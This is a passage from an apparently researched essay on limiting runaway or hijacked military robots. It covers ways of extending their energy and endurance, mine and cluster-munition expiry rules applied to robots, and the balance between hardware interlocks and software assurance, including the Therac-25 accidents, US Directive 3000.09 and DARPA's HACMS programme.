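Engineers have been building charging docks and battery-swapping machines for small drones since the 2000s. *Long-Duration Fully Autonomous Operation of Rotorcraft Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) cites a 24-hour indoor experiment with a single drone in 2007 and machines that changed drone batteries in 2011. In *Long-Duration Autonomy for Small Rotorcraft UAS including Recharging* (2018), Brommer, Malyuta and colleagues describe a drone that used a camera to find and land on its charging station, and operated for up to 11 hours without human help. Several companies now sell docks where drones can land and recharge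 on their own.

Someone who captures a fuel-burning robot can refill it with any suitable fuel. A 20-litre can of diesel holds roughly 200 kWh, as much energy as 1,600 of the quadcopter's batteries. A robot that needs an unusual fuel is harder to refill, but armies prefer common fuels because they simplify supply.

**Solar flight.** Large, light aircraft can store enough solar energy during the day to fly through the night. A Zephyr, with a wingspan of 25 m, stayed up for 67 days in 2025, but Zephyrs can carry only a few kilograms. Skydweller, a solar aircraft with a wingspan of 72 m, made a three-day flight for the US Navy in 2025. It can carry up to about 360 kg, which is more than enough for weapons, so Altmann and Suter's conclusion does not extend to large drones.

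**Power lines.** Hoang and colleagues built a drone that clamps a magnetic core around a live cable and draws energy from the magnetic field. They measured 15 W from a line carrying 100 amperes and about 50 W at 300 amperes, and calculated that 1,000 amperes would give 181 W. The drone draws about 680 W in flight, so it cannot fly continuously on this power. After 7.5 minutes in the air, it would need to charge for 28 minutes at 1,000 amperes or almost six hours at 100 amperes.

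The researchers described the drone's endurance as essentially unlimited, but the longest test lasted just over two hours and included five cycles of flying and charging. They started and stopped the charging by hand and used only about 20% of the battery in each cycle. Later commercial use makes the claim more convincing. Nexithon Technologies' *The drone that lives on the power line it monitors* (2026) describes the Nomad, a 4 kg quadcopter from the Munich company Nomadic Drones that charges on live 420 kV lines. Tyson's *Energy companies deploy drones that can recharge by straddling power lines* (2026) reports that these drones have logged more than 20,000 hours, though they presumably spent most of that time sitting on the line.

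For a robot with this equipment, the battery limits how far it can travel in a day rather than its total distance. Hoang and colleagues' drone could cover about 180 km a day, including charging time, if it flew at 10 m/s along a line carrying 1,000 amperes. The safeguard is to build the robot without this equipment. The magnetic core in their drone weighed 800 g, almost a fifth of the total, so an inspector could easily find it.

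**Beamed power.** A transmitter on the ground can send energy to a drone by laser or microwave. Cawley (2026), in *US DOW invests in wireless laser self-charging tech*, reports that the US Department of War is funding a laser system designed to deliver about a kilowatt at 5,000 feet (1.5 km). That would be more than enough for the example quadcopter. Tom's Hardware's *Laser wireless charging could keep drones airborne indefinitely* describes a receiver that turns 38.49% of the light into electricity, so the quadcopter would need about 880 W of laser light on the receiver to hover. The research is less advanced than some headlines suggest. The prototype receiver pictured in Carey (2026), *Lasers could recharge drones in mid-air to extend flying time*, is attached to a stationary model.

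BAE Systems has a £15.7 million contract to add microwave charging to the PHASA-35, a solar drone with a 35 m wingspan (Szondy, 2026, *Beamed energy from the ground to keep solar-powered drone airborne 24/7*).

Beamed power could even make an energy limit more practical. Suppose a drone's battery lasts only two minutes but a laser keeps recharging it. The drone can stay up for hours within range of the transmitter, but if it leaves the beam or somebody switches the transmitter off, it can fly only about 2 km further at 15 m/s. Armies already use drones powered through a cable, which work in a similar way, to keep cameras and radios in the air. The transmitter needs a separate switch, because an intruder who controlled both the drone and the transmitter could otherwise keep the power on.

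**Biomass.** The best-known attempt to make a military robot that gathers its own fuel was the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), sponsored by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to a University of Maryland project page, it was meant to forage for plant matter to carry out long missions without anyone refuelling it. It could also burn conventional fuels. Renewable Carbon's *Peaceful Diet* reported that the engine's developer, Cyclone Power Technologies, announced in July 2009 that its furnace and steam generator had produced enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine.

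News sites then spread a story that the robot would eat corpses. *Company Says No 'Flesh-Eating' Ground Drones* (2009) quotes headlines such as "Dawn of the corpse-eating robots?" The companies replied that the robot was "strictly vegetarian", in a statement reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Don’t Worry, the Biomass-Eating Robot Will be Vegetarian* (2009). The robot did not exist yet, and Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* said that the hard part was still to come. No army has put an EATR into service.

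The story distracted from the more serious problem that a robot able to gather its own fuel has no fixed endurance. However, it would need a lot of fuel. Dry wood contains about 4.5 kWh per kilogram, and a small steam engine might turn 10% of that into motion. At full power, a 16-horsepower (12 kW) engine would burn more than 25 kg of wood an hour, so the robot would spend much of its time gathering fuel and would leave obvious traces.

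**Nuclear propulsion.** The Burevestnik, a Russian cruise missile, carries a small reactor that heats air to produce thrust. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, estimated from published videos and photographs that the reactor produces about 4.3 MW of heat at cruising speed. The Russian government says a test in October 2025 covered 14,000 km in 15 hours. Norwegian officials confirmed that the missile had flown much longer than before, but gave no figures. Producing that much heat for 15 hours would take about 5.4 tonnes of jet fuel, more than the 3.4 tonnes that Hecla and Kemp use as the missile's total mass.

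Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) describes an analysis that, if correct, means the missile made the first flight of a nuclear-powered aircraft. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported signs of preparations for another test of the missile, which is also called Burevestnik, in August 2026.

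Hecla and Kemp expect radiation and heat to damage the materials, electronics and lubricants of Russia's nuclear-powered missile, limiting its flight to tens to hundreds of hours. But at the speed the Russian government claims, it could reach any point on Earth in less than 22 hours, so this limit would not keep any place out of its range. Its exhaust would leave a radioactive trail that might help others detect it. Shooting it down or waiting for it to crash would not end the danger, because the reactor would contaminate the crash site. In 2019 an explosion during the recovery of a test missile killed at least five people.

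The table rates each method by whether it would let a runaway or hijacked robot exceed its energy limit.

| Method | Energy or power available | State in 2026 | Does it defeat the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock or battery swap | A full charge each time | On sale | Yes, unless a person has to approve each charge |
| Captured fuel | About 10 kWh per litre of diesel | Always possible | Yes, after capture |
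| Sunlight on a small drone | About 7.5 W in full sun | Technically simple | Not in flight, but slowly if the drone can land |
| Sunlight on a large aircraft | Enough for day and night | Flights of up to 67 days | Yes |
| Power line | 15–181 W for a 4.3 kg drone | In commercial use | Yes, near power lines |
| Beamed power | About 1 kW at 1.5 km | In development | No, if the owner can switch off the transmitter |
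| Biomass | Up to 12 kW in the EATR engine | No robot in service | Yes, if the robot can gather enough |
| Nuclear reactor | About 4.3 MW of heat | Flight tests | Yes |

### Keeping people in control of the supply

An owner can leave solar cells, magnetic cores and reactors off a robot. The robot then depends on batteries or fuel from a depot, and whoever runs the depot can limit how much it gets.

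The simplest control is to supply only enough energy for each mission. A quadcopter that has to fly 3 km out and 3 km back, with 2 km in reserve, needs about 50 Wh, which a 0.2 kg battery can hold. The smaller battery also makes the drone lighter, so it can fly about 9 km instead of 8. Even so, the area to search if it goes astray is about 270 square kilometres, less than a quarter of the area with the full battery.

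A manufacturer can make unauthorised charging harder by giving batteries an unusual shape and connector, or by using cells that cannot be recharged. A chip that identifies approved batteries is weaker protection, because the robot's software has to check it and an intruder may be able to change that software. None of these measures will stop a captor with enough time and skill, but they may keep a captured robot from being used again the same day.

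Human control of a robot's energy supply takes a lot of work. A quadcopter that flies for 20 minutes on a battery needs 72 battery changes a day to operate around the clock. An automatic dock does this work more cheaply and keeps soldiers away from enemy fire, so armies have good reasons to use one. For similar reasons, they can then automate deliveries to the dock and the ordering of new batteries. Ukraine already uses ground robots to carry supplies to the front, and in 2021 a Boeing MQ-25 became the first drone to refuel another aircraft in flight.

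If robots eventually do all of this work, the energy limit will no longer depend on people. A fault or intrusion that spread through the supply system could keep combat robots running indefinitely. The owner would have to seize the depots to stop them, and robots could be guarding those depots.

An army can automate most of the energy supply chain but keep one step that only a person can perform, such as unlocking the battery store or turning a key at the dock. That person also needs independent information about which robots are behaving normally. Otherwise an intruder could send false supply orders and trick the staff into charging hijacked robots.

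### The military price of short endurance

The Predator shows why Sparrow doubted that states would accept limits on range and endurance. If a Predator with an endurance of 24 hours has to watch a place 500 km from its base, flying there and back at 135 km/h takes 7.4 hours and leaves 16.6 hours over the target.

| Endurance | Time over the target | Flights needed for a day's constant watch | Reach |
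|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 16.6 hours | 1.4 | 3,240 km |
| 12 hours | 4.6 hours | 5.2 | 1,620 km |
| 8 hours | 0.6 hours | 40 | 1,080 km |

Halving the drone's endurance cuts its time over the target by almost three quarters. With an eight-hour limit, the army would need 40 flights a day to do what it could do before with one or two, and it would have to buy more aircraft or move its bases closer to the enemy. But the drone could still fly 1,080 km one way, far enough to reach many cities.

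The trade-off is better for a robot that works close to its base. A quadcopter that inspects a perimeter within 3 km loses little with a battery of only 50 Wh, and the smaller battery cuts the area it could threaten by more than three quarters. An army can also shorten the endurance of long-range drones during training, when they do not need to watch a distant target for most of a day.

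## Making sure an expired robot is harmless

A robot that carries explosives can still endanger whoever finds it after it runs out of energy. Mines and torpedoes pose the same problem, and since 1907 several treaties have required such weapons to become harmless on their own. The weapons' record in war suggests how well the same approach might work for robots.

### The 1907 rules

*Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) deals mainly with sea mines that explode when a ship touches them. Its first article forbids:

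- unanchored mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them
- anchored mines that remain dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings
- torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target

The drafters wanted to protect peaceful shipping, so they were strictest about weapons that move. A navy can warn ships about an anchored minefield, but a drifting mine or a stray torpedo may turn up anywhere. For anchored mines still in place, the states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. The torpedo is the closest precursor of today's single-use attack drones, since it is powered, steers itself and carries an explosive charge. The convention requires it to become harmless as soon as it misses.

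An anchored mine can detect that it has broken loose because its cable stops pulling on it. In one common design, the cable's pull held the firing switch closed, and a spring opened the switch if the cable broke. These parts could rust or jam after months in seawater. On 10 May 1943, a drifting mine exploded on the shore at Ballymanus, in neutral Ireland, and killed 19 men and boys who had gathered around it.

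The convention was also weak as law. It applies only if every state fighting the war has joined, and it requires states with older mines to convert them "as soon as possible", without a deadline. According to the legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never strictly applied in any war, and it does not cover modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The study nevertheless concludes that it influenced the customary law on sea mines. The convention sets no maximum failure rate, so a navy could formally comply with a mechanism that often jammed.

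### Timers and dying batteries

The United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, covers mines on land and introduced limits on failure rates. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists 107 parties to it. The protocol distinguishes self-destruction, in which a built-in mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine stops working because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

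Anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a backup feature that deactivates them. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. The same figures apply to mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a marked and fenced area that troops monitor.

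In a typical electronic mine, one battery powers both the timer and the fuze. When the time is up, the timer fires the detonator. If the timer fails, the battery keeps draining until it can no longer fire the detonator. If the battery fails early, the mine can't destroy itself, but it can't kill anyone either, because the fuze uses the same battery.

A mine can stay dangerous if its timer breaks while its battery and fuze still work. A frozen timer may also draw less current than a working one, which would make the battery last longer. Designers can reduce this risk by adding a resistor that drains the battery whether or not the timer works.

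The protocol also makes anti-personnel mines easier to find. Each must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that from a single 8-gram piece of iron, equivalent to a ball about 12.5 mm across. This helps because a mine that has failed to destroy itself looks the same whether or not its battery is dead.

The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much looser. They need an effective self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no deadline or maximum failure rate. A mine's main purpose determines which rule applies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Austria declared that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it explodes when somebody tampers with it. A treaty on robots would have the same gap if it set strict expiry rules only for robots designed to attack people.

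### What one in 1,000 means

Amended Protocol II allows up to 10% of mines to fail to self-destruct, but no more than one in 1,000 to still work after the back-up should have disabled them. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up can fail in no more than 1% of those mines. An engineer who tests batteries in ordinary mines and finds that 1% last too long can use that figure only if the two failures are independent. If whatever breaks the timer also preserves the battery, the back-up will fail more often in the mines that need it.

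The table shows the effect for 100,000 activated mines, of which 10,000 fail to self-destruct.

| Back-up failure rate among those 10,000 | Still live after 120 days | Dead but unexploded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 5% | 500 | 9,500 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |

Even in the best row, 100 of the 10,000 mines are still live, and they look the same as the rest, so a clearance team has to treat all 10,000 as dangerous. The protocol also counts only activated mines, which leaves out any that never armed themselves, even though they still contain explosive.

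Proving that a failure rate is low takes many trials. To be 95% confident that no more than one mine in 1,000 fails, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures.

### Claimed and observed reliability

The US military claims to do far better than the protocol requires. In 2020 the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance that an American mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. Proving that directly would take about 500,000 trials without a failure, so the figure presumably comes from multiplying the failure rates of separate mechanisms, which assumes that they fail independently.

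Evidence from the field is less encouraging. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes landmines, the US Congress's audit agency found that self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War failed at 150 times the rate the military had reported. The two rates may not measure the same thing, but if the 2020 claim were wrong by the same factor, the chance would be 900 in 1 million, still just within the protocol's limit.

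The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, notes that the United States last produced these mines in 1997 and that their failure rates are now unpredictable and often unknown. A mine may become safer if its old battery can no longer arm it, but not necessarily if its timer corrodes.

The best-known field study of self-destructing weapons is of the M85, an Israeli submunition, one of the small bombs that a shell or rocket scatters over a target. If its main fuze does not work on impact, a slow-burning fuse is supposed to set it off soon afterwards. Earlier tests had suggested that around 1% would fail. In the study, written for Norwegian People's Aid in 2007, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined places in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired M85s in 2006, and estimated that about 10% had failed.

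Testers usually fire submunitions at flat, hard ground, but in war many land in trees, on slopes or in soft soil. The M85 also had no battery that could run down, so a submunition whose back-up fuse failed could stay dangerous for years.

### The exemption for some cluster munitions

The states that negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008 knew about the M85, and they did not accept self-destruction alone as a safeguard. The convention bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of less than 20 kg each, but exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

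- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and attack a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption sets no maximum failure rate, but its limit on the number of submunitions bounds the damage if the mechanisms are unreliable. At a 10% failure rate, a weapon with nine submunitions leaves an average of 0.9 on the ground, while an American M26 rocket with 644 would leave about 64. The weight condition rules out the M85, which weighs about 300 grams. It also makes submunitions left behind easier to see and raises the cost of each one, which discourages armies from firing them in huge numbers.

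An inspector can count submunitions and weigh them, as with the 400-gram threshold of 1868, but has to test their sensors and programs to check whether each one attacks only one object.

The same combination would suit small attack drones. A rule could limit how many drones one launcher may release and require each drone to have two ways of expiring. The limit on numbers would still protect people if the reliability figures were wrong, but it works only if it covers the whole attack, because an army could otherwise line up 20 launchers with nine drones each.

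### Mine policy up to 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use any anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The United States never joined, and its policy has changed with each recent administration. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed commanders to use anti-personnel mines anywhere in the world, provided the mines were "non-persistent", meaning that they were designed to self-destruct and self-deactivate. This ended an earlier policy that restricted the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The Biden administration returned to a stricter policy in 2022 but announced in late 2024 that it would supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

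In December 2025 the Department of War (2025) again removed the geographic limits through an interim policy, and ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. The interim policy commits the department to non-persistent mines and goes further than Amended Protocol II by requiring every mine, including anti-vehicle and hand-laid ones, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up mechanism. The armed forces must also keep checking the reliability of these mechanisms in stored mines. Ordnance experts have long warned that non-persistent mines often fail, according to the Daily Herald.

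Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026 and that 162 members remain. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty until the war ends. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*.

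Finland's armed forces want to buy a million anti-personnel mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty does not release a country from Amended Protocol II, a separate agreement, but the protocol permits mines with no expiry mechanism inside fenced and monitored areas. It also excuses an army that has to retreat under attack from guarding the fence, even though the mines stay live.

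Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That total includes every kind of mine, so it does not measure how well self-destruction works.

Robots have begun to lay mines as well. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that Russian forces had modified commercial quadcopters to scatter anti-personnel mines in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, killing dozens of civilians. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army is testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, a dispenser that can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (13 hectares).

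If the Volcano's mines only just met the protocol's standard for anti-personnel mines, a full load could leave 96 unexploded after 30 days and about one still live after 120 days. Limiting the vehicle's battery restricts where a runaway mine-layer can go, but it doesn't shorten the time its mines stay dangerous.

### What carries over to robots

An army loses almost nothing when a mine destroys itself, because mines are cheap. Finland's budget comes to about €100 per mine, while a Predator cost millions of dollars. Armies will therefore resist any rule that requires an expensive robot to destroy itself whenever a mission runs late. They have less reason to object to such a rule for single-use attack drones, which they expect to lose anyway.

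Self-deactivation suits a reusable robot better, but an ordinary flat battery does not meet the protocol's definition. The definition requires a component to be irreversibly exhausted, and someone can recharge a robot's battery. A robot with solar cells might recharge itself, so one that has been inactive in a field for two days could start working again as a recovery team approaches.

A designer can make only the weapon expire. The robot keeps its rechargeable battery for driving or flying, but the weapon's firing circuit runs on a small single-use battery with no electrical connection to the main one. Before each mission, a soldier fits a new single-use battery, which costs a few dollars. The firing circuit also needs a resistor to drain any capacitors, which could otherwise hold enough charge to fire the weapon after the battery is dead.

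The battery's capacity and the resistor's resistance determine the weapon's lifetime. A common coin cell stores about 0.2 ampere-hours, so a resistor that draws 10 milliamperes would empty it in about 20 hours. Temperature and manufacturing differences would change that figure, so the owner would have to measure how long the slowest cells take to drain.

Robots should have much shorter deadlines than mines. An army lays a mine to block a road for days or weeks, but the quadcopter in the earlier example can fly for only 22 minutes. Its weapon does not need to work after an hour. A Predator with 24 hours of fuel might need a weapon battery that lasts 30 hours.

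A robot's time limit should start at launch. The one-hour limit in the Hague convention starts when the person who laid the mine stops controlling it. That moment is easy to establish for a mine dropped overboard, but it can be harder for a robot, because a hijacked robot may still appear to be under control.

A separate module also makes reliability easier to prove. A manufacturer can test 3,000 coin cells and firing circuits in heat, cold and damp for the price of a small drone, whereas no army will run 3,000 Predators until they expire. Inspectors should also run some complete robots until their weapons stop working, because testing the modules alone would not reveal every fault that appears once a module is installed, such as a wiring error that connects it to the main battery.

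Armies could apply two other parts of the protocol to robots almost unchanged. It bans any self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device, which attacks people who tamper with the mine, can still work after the mine has stopped working. A robot that defends itself against capture should likewise lose that ability no later than its other weapons stop working. The protocol also requires armies to record how many scattered mines they laid, when they laid them and when the mines should self-destruct. With a similar record for each robot, a recovery team would know how long to wait before approaching.

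The explosive remains dangerous after the robot expires. A dead firing circuit can't set it off, but a fire or a hard blow might, and a captor could remove it and fit another detonator. Modern munitions often use explosives that are less likely to detonate if they burn or fall, and these would make an expired robot safer. A damaged lithium battery can also catch fire hours or days after a crash. Bomb disposal specialists should therefore be the first to approach a robot, even if its weapon has expired on schedule.

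### Self-destruct charges and bystanders

Self-destruction removes the explosive by detonating it, which can injure anyone nearby. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified American BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines in March 2026 photographs from the outskirts of Shiraz, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said several people had died and some of the devices had exploded when people handled them. US Central Command declined to comment.

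The BLU-91/B mine has three self-destruct delay settings, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal, an online archive of identified weapons. The mine is a disc only 12 cm wide, and people who find one cannot know which setting it has. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that it could explode without warning, even days after an aircraft dropped it. A mine that only self-deactivated would spare bystanders this explosion, but its explosive would remain for somebody to find.

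The danger is greater for a robot that travels. A timer can run out anywhere, so a lost ground robot could blow itself up beside a house. Destroying an aircraft in flight may prevent its fuel or warhead from exploding on the ground, but the pieces still fall. If the Fire Scout had carried a destruct charge that went off over Washington, up to 1,430 kg of wreckage would have fallen on the city.

A destruct charge also turns an unarmed robot into an armed one. Half a kilogram of explosive inside a surveillance drone could injure the drone's mechanics if it went off by mistake, and a hijacker who could trigger it could use the drone as a weapon.

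The strongest reason to fit a robot with a self-destruct charge is to keep its technology out of enemy hands. American officials considered sending people to destroy the RQ-170 that came down in Iran, and a built-in charge might have made that mission unnecessary. For most robots, erasing the encryption keys and burning out the main chips would protect the most sensitive information with much less risk to bystanders. These steps would not protect secrets in the shape or materials of a stealthy airframe like the RQ-170's.

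### Vanishing electronics and airframes

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has looked for ways to make equipment disappear without an explosion. In 2013 it began a programme called Vanishing Programmable Resources, mainly to stop enemies from collecting and studying electronics left on a battlefield. In 2015 the research company PARC demonstrated a chip built on stressed glass. A small heater cracked the glass, and the stored stress shattered the chip into tiny pieces within seconds.

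DARPA extended the idea to aircraft later that year with a programme called ICARUS. The agency wanted an unpowered aircraft that could deliver about 3 pounds (1.4 kg) of supplies to a precise spot and then vanish within four hours, or around dawn if that came first. The chemist Paul Kohl and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed a plastic for such uses and presented it in 2019. Sunlight makes an additive release acid, which breaks the plastic's long molecules at one point. They then split into small molecules that turn to liquid or evaporate.

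An airframe made of this plastic would have a limited lifetime that an intruder could not extend by reprogramming the aircraft. The limit would be imprecise, since it would depend on the weather and the time of day. A sun-triggered aircraft that went astray just after dusk could keep flying until morning if it had enough energy.

The technology suits small unarmed gliders much better than combat robots. Motors, batteries and guns contain metal that will not evaporate, and a 350-pound ground robot would need a strong plastic that survives weeks in the sun. A vanishing airframe could make an armed drone more dangerous, because it would leave the explosive charge in the grass without the wings and body that would have helped someone notice it.

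## Dividing the work between hardware limits and software assurance

Size limits, small batteries and expiring weapons restrict a robot whatever its program does, but they don't determine what it does before its energy runs out. A sentry robot with power for 20 minutes can shoot the wrong person in the first minute, and only its software or a human operator can prevent that. An owner therefore has to decide which dangers to leave to hardware and which to software.

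### What each can promise

An energy limit lets the owner promise that a robot will not travel farther than a certain distance or operate longer than a certain time. An engineer can check the promise by charging the battery and running the robot until it stops. The limit holds for every program, including an intruder's, but it does not protect people inside the permitted distance.

Lin and colleagues describe a robot that enters a building where terrorists are hiding, just as a girl chasing a ball runs towards it. Her safety doesn't depend on the size of the robot's battery, but on software that recognises a child, or an operator who does. Lin and colleagues thought a robot might be less likely than a soldier to shoot her, because it feels no fear, and that matching human performance might be good enough at first. They also cite Noel Sharkey's worry that a patrol robot might mistake a child's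 ice cream cone for a weapon.

Software can also restrict where and when a robot operates. A geofence, for example, is a boundary stored in the robot's memory. The program repeatedly compares the robot's position with the boundary and makes the robot turn back or stop before crossing it. Unlike the circle set by a battery's range, a geofence can follow a river or go around a school.

A geofence is also easy to strengthen or weaken, because changing it doesn't require altering a drone's motors or battery. In January 2015, after a hobbyist's DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn, DJI issued an update that created a no-fly zone extending 25 km from the centre of Washington. Ten years later, another update replaced the company's American no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

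A software limit depends on an intact program, a correct boundary and accurate sensors, while an energy limit depends on the battery and on nobody recharging it. Few faults or attacks would defeat both, which is the main reason to use them together.

### The order of precedence

Safety engineers have a general rule for choosing between safeguards. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how American weapons programmes should identify hazards and reduce them. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, reproduces its ranking of safeguards, which runs from the most to the least effective. The five steps are listed here with examples for robots:

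1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design. An army that only wants to watch a fence can buy a robot without a gun.
2. If that is impossible, alter the design to reduce the risk, for example by fitting a smaller battery.
3. Add features or devices that interrupt an accident, such as end-stops on a gun or an interlock, a physical device that blocks a dangerous action unless a separate condition is met.
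4. Provide warnings, such as an alarm that sounds when the robot leaves its route.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The rule dates back at least to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, an earlier version of the standard, which had four steps in much the same order: design, safety devices, warnings, and procedures and training.

The ranking puts both a geofence and an interlock on the third step, so it does not place all hardware above all software. But the standard has separate rules for software, because a program's probability of failure is hard to estimate and experience with older programs is a poor guide. It classifies each software function by how much control the function has and whether anything independent could prevent an accident.

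If a software error alone could cause a catastrophe, the developers have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code. If redundant, independent mechanisms such as good interlocks could prevent the catastrophe, the developers may omit the code analysis, which can save a good deal of work, but they still have to do thorough safety testing.

The first step is hard to apply to weapons because they are meant to be dangerous. It works best for capabilities the mission does not need, such as a 20 km range on a 6 km patrol. According to the standard, a measure designed for one purpose can also create hazards elsewhere. For example, a self-destruct charge that protects a drone's secrets can endanger its mechanics.

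### What happened when software replaced interlocks

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target on a turntable. This beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and if it came on while the target was out of position, it hit the patient directly.

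The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six people, at least three of whom died as a result.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and published their findings in 1993. At a hospital in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The program did not register part of the correction and delivered the strong beam without the target in place. In Washington State, the cause was a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. The program checked the turntable only when the counter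 was not zero, so it skipped the check if the operator pressed a button just as the counter returned to zero.

The manufacturer's safety analysis had left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Testers were unlikely to find either error, because each occurred only if an operator acted within a few seconds or less.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the software of the Therac-25 in Texas, but when operators triggered it, the interlocks blew fuses and the machine stopped without hurting anyone. This is unusually good evidence for interlocks, because the same error occurred with and without them. It is weaker evidence of what modern software methods could achieve, since a single programmer had written most of the Therac-25's software, with little documentation. Interlocks can also fail, and the part that broke in the South African gun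 accident was mechanical.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to weapons that select targets on their own and to many that only help an operator to do so. Its requirements on time, place and failure are:

- **Time and area.** Testing, training and procedures must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's and operators' intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.
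- **Failure.** The weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.
- **Interference.** Hardware and software must have safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that could follow from an unintended attack or from interference by an unauthorised party. For system safety, the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E.

The directive's definition of failure includes malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, false signals, cyberattacks and sabotage of the supply chain. But under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not reducing the risk as far as possible.

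The directive sets no maximum time, distance or failure rate, and developers may meet its requirements with hardware, software or both. Its rule on time and area covers only engagements, so a robot that stops shooting at the right moment complies even if it then drives 50 km with a loaded gun. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not have covered the US Army's runaway Shadow.

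The directive makes software assurance harder by requiring officials to confirm, before a weapon enters service, that the armed forces can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but an intruder may be able to use the same update process to install other software, and each update can invalidate earlier tests and proofs. The directive therefore requires retesting after changes to check that critical safety features still work.

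The text may soon change. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the latest version dated from January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that it was due in early September. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide.

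Soon after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Less testing would weaken software assurance more than it would weaken an energy limit, because an engineer can check the limit in an afternoon.

How closely the department follows its own rules is uncertain. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2023 version replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with the weaker "will", though a Pentagon official said the change was not intentional. Officials also told a congressional watchdog that AI weapons and other projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to an article on the watchdog's October 2026 report (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't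 always followed, report shows*).

### The strongest case for software

Robot software that is almost impossible to take over could reduce the risk of hijacking at every distance without shortening any mission. The best evidence that engineers can build it comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017.

HACMS relied on formal verification, in which engineers specify precisely what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code does it. A proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including those that nobody thought to test. It could have ruled out the Therac-25's counter error, however rarely that error occurred.

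The programme's teams worked on a small commercial quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A separate team of professional hackers took control of the original quadcopter. The engineers then rewrote its flight software in languages that rule out common errors, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a task.

They also divided the software on the aircraft's mission computers into compartments. A small kernel called seL4 kept the compartments apart. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may use. Mathematicians and engineers in Australia had already proved that seL4's code matched its specification.

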